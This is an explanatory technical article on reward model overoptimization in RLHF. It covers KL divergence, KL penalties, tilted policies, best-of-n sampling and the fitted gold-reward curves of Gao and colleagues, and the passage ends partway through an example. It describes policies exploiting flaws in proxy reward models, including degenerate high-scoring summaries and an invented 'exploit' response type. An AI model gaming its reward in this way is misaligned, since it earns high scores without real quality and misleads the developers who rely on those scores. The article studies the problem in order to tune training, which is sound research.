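# How gold reward rises and falls with KL distance from the initial policy, and what this implies for KL penalties

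## What are a reward model, an initial policy and KL distance?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on judgements of whole answers. A model first learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and RLHF then shifts it towards answers that score well on some measure of quality. That measure is nearly always a stand-in for actual quality, because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, and paying a person to judge every answer produced in training would cost far too much. At first, the answers improve as the score rises. If training goes on, the score keeps rising but the answers get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. It is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

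In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) plotted how a stand-in for true quality changed as a model moved away from its starting point, measuring the distance by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The training method also uses KL divergence as a penalty to keep the model near its starting point, so the plot is directly relevant to how strong that penalty should be.

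### One prompt through training

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a twenty-year-old man writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, at the beach, and asks for tips. The post is the prompt, x, and a summary of it is a response, y.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Here an action is a whole response, so the policy is the language model itself, which defines a probability distribution π(y|x) over responses y to a prompt x. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The initial policy, π₀, is the model just before reinforcement learning. For Stiennon and colleagues, it was a model already trained to imitate human summaries of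 Reddit posts.

Suppose a labeller sees two summaries of the beach post. One mentions the poster's date with a girl he met a few days ago and his question about what to bring. The other mentions that this is his first date ever and that he is nervous. The labeller picks the second. Stiennon and colleagues collected about 65,000 comparisons of this kind and trained a reward model on them. A reward model is a separate network that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a single number, r(x, y).

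How a pile of choices turns into a number is a question in statistics, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual answer, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)]))

A gap of 1 means a 73% chance that the person picks y₁, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only gaps, so adding ten to every score would change no prediction, and a reward of zero has no meaning by itself. Experimenters therefore have to choose where to set zero. Gao and colleagues set it at the initial policy's average score, so their curves start at zero.

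Once the reward model is trained, the policy generates responses to a new batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Most work on this subject uses one of two algorithms.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older of the two methods. It uses a second network, the value function, to predict the expected reward. The advantage is the actual reward minus this prediction. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable, but a single noisy batch could change these probabilities far too much. To limit this, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced a clipped objective. It tracks the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability under the policy that generated the batch, and removes the incentive to push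 that ratio outside a narrow band around 1. Clipping limits how fast the policy moves, but not how far it can eventually move from π₀.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not use the value function. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses earn 1 and the other two earn 0, their advantages are +1 and −1 respectively. If all four earn the same reward, the prompt provides no learning signal. The rest of the method follows PPO. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) lists DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, among GRPO's successes.

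### How far the policy has moved

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the standard definition of KL divergence, which for a trained policy π and its starting point π₀ reads:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = average, over responses y drawn from π, of log [ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

To estimate the KL distance for a prompt, experimenters sample responses from the trained policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the initial policy, and average the logarithms of these ratios. They then average the results over prompts. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

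A prompt with only two possible responses makes the arithmetic easy. Say the initial policy gives A and B half the time each, and training raises A to 90%. A is now 1.8 times as likely as before, and B one fifth as likely:

KL = 0.9 × log 1.8 + 0.1 × log 0.2 = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats

Before the first update the two policies are identical, so every ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the KL distance is zero. The distance is positive whenever the policies differ. In this example it can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, which it reaches when the policy always answers A. Making a rare response common produces a much larger KL distance. If A had started as one in a hundred responses, raising it to half of all responses would produce a distance of 1.61 nats.

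KL divergence is not strictly a distance, because it depends on which policy comes first (swapping them in the 90% example gives 0.51 instead of 0.37). The term "KL distance" is fine as long as the trained policy always comes first. Gao and colleagues also use its square root, d, which is about 0.61 in the same example.

Suppose someone keeps sampling from π₀ until a response lands in a chosen set. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* points out that the KL divergence of this procedure is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under π₀. Six nats therefore corresponds to accepting only about 1 in 400 of the initial policy's responses, and ten nats to about 1 in 22,000. In a response of many tokens, the logarithms add up across tokens, so a long response can reach a KL divergence of several nats through small changes at each token.

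KL distance measures how far the policy has moved from the initial policy, but not in what direction. Gao and colleagues note that a change unrelated to the reward increases KL without improving the policy on any measure, and that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a lot while adding little KL.

### The KL penalty and the tilted policy

The reward model learned from responses that resemble those of the initial policy, and there is less reason to trust its scores further out. The common precaution is to charge the policy for the distance it covers. Training then maximises

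(average reward of responses drawn from π) − λ × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The KL coefficient λ, which many papers write as β, sets the minimum gain in reward that justifies each nat of KL distance. At λ = 0.1, a move of 5 nats must raise the reward by at least 0.5. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey by Liu and colleagues, mentions research into how to use a "KL budget".

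Stiennon and colleagues subtracted the penalty from the reward of each response. They said that it keeps the policy exploring instead of collapsing onto one kind of answer, and that it keeps responses close to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason is the relevant one for overoptimization. *Part I* (2025) explains that GRPO adds the penalty directly to the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

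This objective has an exact solution, which is unusual for anything to do with large neural networks. The best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / λ) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the tilted policy: the initial policy with each response reweighted by an exponential of its reward. The proof is short. Take logarithms of the formula, solve for r and put the result back into the objective, which becomes λ log Z(x) − λ KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on π. The second is never above zero, and it reaches zero only when π equals π*.

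For the two-response prompt, with a reward of 1 for A and 0 for B, the formula gives:

| λ | Probability of A | KL distance (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 0.69 |

The only reward in the formula is the one used in training, so two responses with equal reward keep their relative odds under π₀, even if one is actually far better. As λ shrinks, nearly all the probability moves to the response that the reward model scores highest. A response with zero probability under π₀ still has zero probability at any λ.

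Training would end at the tilted policy if it converged perfectly. Actual PPO or GRPO runs stop earlier or drift elsewhere, so λ alone does not determine a run's final KL distance.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling optimizes against a reward model without training the policy. It draws n responses from the initial policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. With n = 1, this is the same as sampling from the initial policy, and increasing n makes the selection stronger. Because it has no learning rate or value function that could introduce errors, it is a simple method to compare with reinforcement learning in experiments.

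It also has a simple formula for KL distance. Rank everything that π₀ might write by reward, and let u be the fraction of it that a given response beats. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that response by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Average the logarithm of this factor over the winning responses and the result is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With best-of-n sampling, the KL distance is 0.64 nats for 4 samples and 3.2 nats for 64. Going from 1,000 samples to 60,000 raises it only from about 5.9 nats to about 10. This is why OpenAI recommends best-of-n only for small amounts of optimization and uses reinforcement learning beyond that.

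Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula, which papers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. Their counterexample is again the two-response prompt, where the true KL distance stays below 0.69 nats however many samples one draws, while the formula gives 5.9 at n = 1,000 and keeps growing with n. The ranking argument fails there because the same two responses recur and tie. The formula is close to right when repeats among the n samples are very unlikely, which is a reasonable assumption for free-form text of any length but a poor one for prompts whose answer is a single word or a multiple-choice letter.

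### Proxy reward, gold reward and reasoning models

The proxy reward is the score that training or best-of-n selection maximises. The gold reward is the score that stands in for true quality in an experiment, and nobody trains the policy on it. Overoptimization is the stage at which proxy reward still rises while gold reward falls. *Lecture 9*, which accompanies Lambert's RLHF Book, says that overoptimized answers can be wordy and confident, scoring well but helping no more than before, or can contain rare tokens that happen to trigger a quirk of the reward model.

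Ideally the gold reward would be human judgement, but drawing a curve takes many judgements at many points along a run, which is expensive. Gao and colleagues used a large reward model instead of human judges, so their experiment doesn't measure any gap between that model's scores and what people want.

Reinforcement learning has since spread from chat and summaries to reasoning. Reasoning RL trains a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers. In the simplest case, the reward comes from an automatic checker that compares the model's final answer with the known solution or runs the model's program against tests. Lambert calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

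Many tasks, such as writing an essay or giving advice, have no checker comparable to a test suite for code. For these, developers use a learned reward model, a judge model (a second language model that grades the response), a rubric of criteria for the particular prompt, or a comparison with a reference answer. Some training runs combine checkers with these substitutes. According to Lambert, the last stage of DeepSeek-R1's training used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general use. All of the substitutes are proxies, and so is a flawed checker, such as a set of tests that a wrong program can pass.

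Anyone who sets a KL coefficient still has to ask at what KL distance gold reward peaks, and whether a KL penalty changes that peak or only stops the policy earlier on the same curve.

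## What shape does the gold-reward curve have?

### The curve with human raters

The earliest version of the curve used human judges. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of summarisation policies with PPO against one 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using a different KL coefficient for each. Smaller coefficients produced more heavily optimized policies. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the Reddit posters had written for their own posts, and the share of comparisons a policy won was its gold reward.

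Light optimization improved the summaries. With heavier optimization, the labellers' preference fell short of what the reward model predicted. Eventually, labellers liked policies with higher reward model scores less.

One of the policies ended up 250 nats from the initial policy. Summaries were supposed to stay under 48 tokens, so the distance is more than 5 nats per token, which makes a typical token about 180 times as likely as it was before training. In one post, somebody had left a password saved on a work computer, and their replacement now spent all day watching Netflix. The policy's summary begins "employee stubbornly postponees replacement citing personal reasons despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Nearly the same misspelt phrases appear in its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, a job search and a gymnastics hobby. Stiennon and colleagues note that these summaries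 still convey the rough gist of each post.

More ordinary settings gave much smaller distances. Against the same reward model, KL coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies at 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, so halving the coefficient multiplied the KL distance by five. The final policies, trained with a coefficient of 0.05 against a later reward model, ended at 18 nats for the 1.3-billion-parameter policy and 14 nats for the 6.7-billion-parameter one. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

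Stiennon and colleagues also had people rate best-of-n samples, up to n = 2,048, or about 6.6 nats. They selected the winners with three learned reward models and with ROUGE, a formula that measures how much wording a summary shares with a reference summary. Human preference peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the reward models. So the fall in human preference doesn't depend on the proxy being a neural network.

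If people prefer a policy's output about half the time, measuring that rate with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 2,500 comparisons per point on the curve. Fitting a formula to the curve, and then seeing how the formula changes with reward model size, would multiply the number of comparisons needed.

### A reward model in place of the raters

Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by treating a reward model's scores as the true quality. They used the setup of InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI had trained to follow written instructions. The prompts were instructions for a broad range of language tasks, and the initial policies were GPT-3 models trained to imitate human-written answers. The gold reward came from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had already trained for InstructGPT.

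To build the proxies, they took pairs of responses to the same prompt and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held out 10% for testing, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They also trained two smaller models, but dropped them because their accuracy was barely better than chance. Each proxy therefore learned to predict the gold model's preferences from a limited sample, just as an ordinary reward model learns to predict those of human labellers.

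The gold model has to be bigger than the proxy for the comparison to be realistic. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same kind of setup, explains that people's preferences are too complex for a finite network to capture. A proxy as large as its gold model might copy it almost perfectly, leaving little overoptimization to study.

To put proxy and gold scores on the same axis, Gao and colleagues scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1, besides setting zero at the initial policy's average. They also rescaled each proxy's scores until its predicted preferences matched the gold model's degree of confidence. This was necessary because the proxies' training labels showed only which of two responses the gold model scored higher, not how close the scores were. Rescaling doesn't change the ranking of responses, so it doesn't affect which one best-of-n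 selects.

For the main curves, they held the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the proxy. They optimized against each proxy with both PPO and best-of-n. The PPO runs had no KL penalty (λ = 0), except in separate experiments on the penalty itself. Without a penalty, the policy keeps moving away from where it started, so one run covers the whole range of KL distances and each checkpoint gives a point on the curve. Stiennon and colleagues had to train a separate policy for each point.

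OpenAI's post on Goodhart's law describes an even more efficient method for best-of-n, which estimates the whole curve from one large batch of responses. Suppose we have four responses to a prompt and want to estimate the gold reward of best-of-2. Four responses make six possible pairs. The response with the highest proxy reward wins three of them, the next wins two, the third wins one, and the worst wins none. The estimate is therefore the average of their gold rewards with weights 3/6, 2/6, 1/6 and 0. In general, with N responses ranked from worst to best by proxy reward, the response in position i wins in C(i − 1, n − 1) of the C(N, n) possible groups of size n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. We can therefore use the same N responses to estimate the gold reward for every n up to N.

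The curve only appears after averaging over many prompts. On a single prompt the gold reward jumps about, as one of Gao and colleagues' examples shows. The prompt is a riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", and the proxy is a small one, with 12 million parameters:

| n | Response selected | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
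| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The proxy reward cannot fall as n grows, since a larger batch always contains the earlier winner. The gold reward falls, then recovers. The last row also shows a weakness of the setup, because the gold model gives its highest score to a sentence about potholes when the answer to the riddle is a sponge.

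### The two fitted formulas

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against d, the square root of KL distance. For small changes, KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so d behaves like a distance. In the two-response prompt from earlier, moving response A from 50% to 60% gives a KL distance of 0.020 nats, and moving it to 70% gives 0.082. Doubling the change in probability roughly quadruples the KL distance, so d roughly doubles. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues explained that they used KL mostly because earlier work had.

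For best-of-n, the gold reward R followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α and β are positive constants fitted to the data. Their values differ between the two methods and change with the proxy. Both formulas give R = 0 at the initial policy, where d = 0.

If β were zero, gold reward would rise in proportion to d in both formulas. The β term bends the curves downwards, and Gao and colleagues attribute this bend mostly to responses unlike those on which the proxy was trained. In the best-of-n formula, the term subtracts βd², which is β times the KL distance, so the gold reward is a square-root gain minus a linear loss. In the reinforcement learning formula, it subtracts βd log d, which grows more slowly than βd², so the curve comes down more gently. At 1 nat, log d is zero and the gold reward in this second formula equals α.

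Gao and colleagues tried several formulas and kept the ones that fitted best, rather than deriving them from theory. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still describes the same general shape, with gold reward growing like √KL at first and decreasing beyond some critical distance. The logarithmic formula also fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For these methods, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it had half the error of a quadratic in KL.

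### How well the formulas predict

A formula with two adjustable constants can easily fit a smooth hump, so testing it on new data is more informative. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the gold scores well.

This is good evidence, but it covers a narrow range. A 60-fold increase in samples, from 1,000 to 60,000, increases KL distance by only about 70% and d, the variable in the formula, by only 30% (from 2.4 to 3.2). The result supports extending the curve modestly, but gives little reason to trust the formula at several times the distance.

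For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues fitted the constants to the low-KL part of each curve and checked them against the rest. They use the term "true advance prediction" only for the best-of-n test, where they had fixed the formula before collecting the later data.

The logarithmic formula also has a known flaw at the origin. Its slope is

dR/dd = α − β − β log d

and as d approaches zero, −log d grows without limit, so the slope becomes infinite. Taken literally, the formula implies that the very first step of training improves the policy at an unlimited rate per unit of d. Gao and colleagues say that it probably doesn't hold there. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which gives a finite slope of α at the origin, but this version extrapolated much worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βd^γ), which has a finite slope too but needs a third constant. The best fits made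 γ very small, and a power law with small γ behaves almost exactly like the logarithm.

The flaw has a limited effect because a logarithm grows so slowly. Even at one ten-thousandth of the KL distance where gold reward peaks, the slope is only about 4.6β. But α can't be read as the initial rate of improvement under reinforcement learning, as it can in the best-of-n formula.

Gao and colleagues had less success fitting the proxy reward. On the best-of-n plots it is nearly a straight line in d, but it bends slightly, and a straight-line fit worked poorly. Fits using the gold-reward formulas had much smaller values of β and consistently underestimated the proxy reward at higher KL distances. After an early bend, the proxy reward for both methods seemed to grow roughly linearly in d.

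The formulas are awkward to use in practice because they describe true quality, which a developer training a real model can measure only through occasional, expensive evaluations. The developer sees the proxy reward at every step, but there is no equally good formula for it. If there were, a departure from that formula might serve as a warning.

The fits call for caution for two other reasons. Gao and colleagues mostly used default PPO settings, and they say other settings might produce different trends. They also warn that the synthetic setup may not carry over to real training, because reward models tend to resemble each other. The gold model and its proxies share an architecture, so a proxy may match its gold model more closely than any reward model matches people. In the setup's favour, they saw visually similar curves in a second environment, WebGPT, in which a model answers questions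 by browsing the web.

### Where the peak lies

The formulas give the position and height of the peak directly, by setting the slope to zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at

d* = α / 2β

and putting this back into the formula gives the gold reward there:

R* = α² / 4β

Gold reward peaks at d* = α/2β, so the peak KL is d*², or α²/4β². The caption of Gao and colleagues' plot of predicted maximum scores mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum gold score. The maximum score equals d* only when α = 2.

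For reinforcement learning, setting α − β − β log d to zero gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1)

R* = βd*

and the peak KL is exp(2α/β − 2).

The exponential makes the reinforcement learning peak much harder to forecast than the best-of-n peak. A reinforcement learning run whose gold reward peaks at 10 nats has an α/β of about 2.15. Overestimating that ratio by 10% from early data would move the predicted peak to 15.4 nats. The same error for a best-of-n curve would move the predicted peak from 10 nats to 12.1.

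### How much a missed peak costs

Missing the peak by that much turns out to be cheap. The calculation here is algebra on the two formulas and does not come from Gao and colleagues' paper. Let u be the distance as a fraction of the peak distance, u = d/d*. For reinforcement learning, the peak condition means that α = β(1 + log d*). Substituting this into the formula gives

R = βd(1 + log d* − log d) = βd* × u(1 − log u)

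Since R* = βd*, the fraction of the peak gain that remains is

R/R* = u(1 − log u)

For best-of-n, α = 2βd*, and the same steps give

R/R* = u(2 − u)

α and β have dropped out, so all reinforcement learning curves that obey the formula are the same apart from horizontal and vertical stretching. The same holds among best-of-n curves. KL distance is the square of d, so a policy at twice the KL distance where gold reward peaks has u = √2, or about 1.41. The table gives the share of the peak gain that a policy keeps.

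| KL distance, as a multiple of the peak KL | Reinforcement learning | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 68% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 85% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 92% | 83% |
| 4 | 61% | 0% |
| 7.4 | 0% | −195% |

With reinforcement learning, stopping at half the peak KL loses about 5% of the gain, and going to double the peak KL loses about 8%. The average gold reward falls back to that of the initial policy at e² (about 7.4) times the peak KL. Best-of-n has a sharper peak and loses its whole gain at four times its peak KL. Near the peak, the same proportional error in d reduces the gain twice as much for best-of-n as for reinforcement learning.

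For example, a run that stopped at the 15.4 nats forecast above, when the true peak was at 10 nats, would keep about 97% of the gain.

This may also explain how the final summarisation policies did so well at 14 and 18 nats. OpenAI wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation could typically reach around 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. If the policy at 18 nats had peaked at 10, the formula implies that it still kept about 95% of its best gain. The comparison is loose, because the formula comes from a different task and Stiennon and colleagues measured a win rate instead of a reward, but it shows that a policy can be well past its peak and still far better than the initial policy.

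The flat top also makes the peak hard to find by experiment. If training raises the rate at which people prefer a policy's answers from 40% to 60%, every policy between half and double the peak KL is within about 1.6 percentage points of the best result. With 2,500 comparisons for each policy, the difference between two policies has a standard error of 1.4 points, so human evaluation could barely distinguish the peak from a point at twice its KL distance. Detecting that a policy has collapsed takes far fewer comparisons.

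Overshooting the peak by a given factor loses more gold reward when the factor applies to training steps than when it applies to KL distance. Gao and colleagues observed that, without a penalty, KL distance grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the steps. A run that trains for twice as many steps as it needed to reach the peak ends at four times the KL distance at the peak and keeps only 61% of the peak gain. At about 2.7 times as many steps, none of the gain is left.

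The lower rows of the table are less reliable than the middle ones because they assume the formula holds far from the peak. The formula has gold reward falling forever as d increases, which no experiment can confirm. At 25 times the KL where gold reward peaks, it predicts a loss three times as large as the best gain. The 250-nat summaries suggest that at least the direction is right.

### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n

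The table measures each method against its own peak, and the peaks come at different KL distances. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement in gold reward. It also reaches a larger KL distance before overoptimization begins, so its whole curve is stretched to the right.

They attribute the difference to how the two methods search. Best-of-n stays near the initial policy because it only chooses among that policy's responses, and its KL distance grows with the logarithm of n. Each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced, so the changes accumulate. Some of these changes may be side effects, such as a shift in wording or style that earns no reward, and with λ at zero the training objective doesn't penalize the KL distance they add.

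Stiennon and colleagues had already seen the same difference in KL with human labellers. When a PPO policy and a best-of-n policy had the same average proxy reward, labellers judged their summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy was further from the initial policy. The difference therefore doesn't come from using a reward model as the judge.

KL distance therefore can't be used to judge which of two methods has optimized harder. As OpenAI's post puts it, "Not all nats are equal." Within a single method, KL distance still gives smooth, repeatable curves, which is why the formulas work.

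Proxy reward is a better scale than KL distance for comparing the two methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against proxy reward, the curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning still started with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, meaning it needed a bigger rise in proxy reward to match best-of-n's gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak.

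A KL distance that is safe for one method therefore can't be assumed safe for the other. OpenAI's 10 nats for reinforcement learning is about the distance best-of-n reaches with 60,000 samples, but using that many would probably overshoot the peak, because gold reward under best-of-n peaks at a smaller KL distance and then falls faster.

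## Why does gold reward rise and then fall?

Gao and colleagues fitted their formulas to data, so the formulas describe the rise and fall in gold reward but don't explain it. Probability theory explains the rise quite well. For the fall, it rules out the simplest explanation, random noise in the proxy.

### The square-root ceiling

Take one prompt, and let μ be the average gold reward of the initial policy's responses to it. Suppose the gold reward is sub-Gaussian, which roughly means that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. Formally, there is a number σ such that, for every t,

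average over π₀ of exp(t × (gold − μ)) ≤ exp(t²σ²/2)

For a normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation and the two sides are equal. Any reward with a fixed minimum and maximum also qualifies.

Under this assumption, no policy can gain more than σ√(2·KL) over the initial policy. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* includes a proof of a few lines. It starts from a fact about the tilted policy: the penalised objective can never exceed λ log Z. With (gold − μ) as the reward, this gives

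gain − λ × KL ≤ λ log [average over π₀ of exp((gold − μ)/λ)] ≤ σ²/(2λ)

so that gain ≤ λ × KL + σ²/(2λ). This holds for every positive λ, so we can pick the λ that makes the right-hand side smallest. That is σ/√(2·KL), where both terms equal σ√(KL/2), and their sum is σ√(2·KL).

In this proof, λ is only a number to minimise over, so the bound applies whether or not training used a KL penalty. It covers PPO, best-of-n and even a policy trained directly on the gold reward. With σ = 1, the gain is at most 2 at a KL distance of 2 nats and at most 4 at 8 nats.

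Best-of-n comes close to this ceiling when the reward is normally distributed and the proxy is perfect. The best of 10 responses averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a ceiling of 1.67. The best of 1,000 averages 3.24, compared with a ceiling of 3.44.

With an imperfect proxy the curve starts less steeply. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied robots that choose among sampled plans with a learned reward model, which involves the same mathematics as the tilted policy. For small distances, they show that the gold gain is approximately

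√2 × ρ × σ × d

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward and ρ is its correlation with the proxy, both measured on the initial policy's responses. The initial slope therefore depends on how well the proxy ranks what the initial policy already writes.

### An exact formula for the gain

The square-root law is a ceiling, and Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, replaced it with an equation. If π* is the tilted policy for a reward r, the gain in r is exactly

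λ × [KL(π* ‖ π₀) + KL(π₀ ‖ π*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the KL divergences in both directions. To prove the formula, we take logarithms in the definition of the tilted policy and solve for r, which gives r = λ log(π*/π₀) + λ log Z. The average of r is λ KL(π* ‖ π₀) + λ log Z under π* and −λ KL(π₀ ‖ π*) + λ log Z under π₀. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the log Z terms and gives the formula.

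The exact formula generalises the √KL scaling, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that it "disproves" it. The two agree when the reward is normally distributed. Tilting a normal distribution with standard deviation σ raises its mean by σ²/λ without changing its spread. The KL divergence is then σ²/(2λ²) in either direction, so the exact formula gives λ × σ²/λ² = σ²/λ. The square-root law gives σ × √(σ²/λ²), which is also σ²/λ.

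They differ for other rewards. In the earlier two-response prompt, where A earns 1, B earns 0 and each starts at 50%, σ is 0.5:

| λ | KL distance (nats) | Actual gain | σ√(2·KL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.231 | 0.236 |
| 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.500 | 0.588 |

The gain can't go above 0.5, because the policy can do no better than always answering A. Unlike the square root, the exact formula levels off at this limit. So √KL is not exact for all rewards, but it is a good approximation near the start, and throughout if the reward is close to normally distributed.

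Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared the exact curve with PPO, GRPO and best-of-n on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter model and giving safe answers with a 7-billion-parameter model. Best-of-n stayed close to the theoretical limit up to n = 10,000. PPO and GRPO stayed far below it at every KL distance tested, even after an extensive search for good settings. The theory of tilted policies therefore explains the general shape of a reinforcement learning curve better than its height.

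The formula also covers only the reward that the policy was trained on. If that reward is a proxy, the formula gives the gain in proxy reward, which never falls as λ shrinks. Explaining the fall in gold reward requires a formula that includes both the proxy and gold rewards.

### When gold reward stops rising

Bakshi and Bose provide one. As λ shrinks and 1/λ grows, the tilted policy's gold reward changes at a rate of

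covariance of gold and proxy reward, among the policy's current responses

The covariance between proxy and gold reward is positive when responses with a higher proxy reward also tend to have a higher gold reward. So gold reward rises as long as the proxy ranks the current policy's responses more or less correctly, and it peaks when the covariance reaches zero. After that, the policy's responses with a higher proxy reward tend to have a lower gold reward.

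Explaining the fall therefore requires explaining why a proxy that correlates positively with gold reward on the initial policy's responses would later correlate negatively with it.

### Why ordinary noise is not enough

The most obvious possible cause is noise in the reward model. The model learns from limited data, so its scores are slightly wrong, and a policy optimized for high scores will partly select for outputs that the model overrates by chance. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification.

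Let the gold reward X be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Let the proxy be X + Z, where Z is normal noise with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, independent of X. Among responses with proxy reward p, the average gold reward is

p × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

If the noise varies as much as the gold reward, then on average half of any proxy score is noise and half is gold reward. The gold reward therefore keeps rising with the proxy score, but half as fast.

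The same is true along the KL axis. The tilted policy multiplies each response's probability by exp((X + Z)/λ), which is exp(X/λ) × exp(Z/λ). Since X and Z are independent, each factor acts on its own variable. X moves up by σ²/λ and Z moves up by τ²/λ, at a KL distance of (σ² + τ²)/(2λ²). In terms of KL distance, the gold gain is

ρσ√(2·KL), where ρ = σ/√(σ² + τ²)

This is the same square-root curve, multiplied by the correlation ρ between proxy and gold reward. When gold reward and noise have equal variances, ρ is 0.71, so the noise reduces the gain by 29% at every KL distance and never produces a peak.

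At a fixed λ, however, the gold gain is σ²/λ with or without the noise. The noise only makes the policy move further from the initial policy to reach it. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also derive an expression for how much gold reward is lost by training on a proxy instead of the gold reward. The expression includes the proxy's error as exp(error/λ), and they conclude that the loss grows exponentially as λ shrinks. That can happen, but when the error is independent noise, their expression equals zero at every λ. The loss comes from a dependence between the error and the gold reward, which the exponential magnifies.

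The argument extends beyond normal distributions. If the error is independent of the gold reward, the covariance of gold and proxy under the tilted policy is the variance of the gold reward, which can't be negative. This requires only that the averages defining the tilted policy are finite. Gao and colleagues likewise conclude from their own, narrower formula that, because their gold curves did fall, either the noise broke these assumptions or something else was going on.

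### Errors on rare responses

Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which the proxy works on ordinary responses but fails on unusual ones. For example, if longer answers were always better in the reward model's training data, the reward model would learn to score longer answers higher. A policy trained on it would then write longer and longer answers, well past the point where length helps. Gao and colleagues had seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

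Three types of response are enough to make gold reward rise and then fall. In an invented example, the initial policy gives an ordinary answer 89.9% of the time, a good answer 10% of the time, and an exploit, which is a bad answer that the reward model scores as excellent, 0.1% of the time.

| Type | Initial probability | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.899 | 0 | 0 |
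| Good | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 2 | −2 |

On the initial policy's responses this is an excellent proxy. Its correlation with gold reward is 0.91. If a tester draws pairs of responses of different types, the proxy ranks 98.9% of them correctly. Tilting gives the following policies. (The last column is a different measure of distance, which becomes useful below.)

| λ | Share of exploits | Proxy reward | Gold reward | KL distance (nats) | χ² divergence |
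|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no training | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 6.6% | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 6.4 |
| 0.333 | 12.2% | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.35 | 17.6 |
| 0.25 | 31.9% | 1.22 | −0.05 | 2.66 | 104 |

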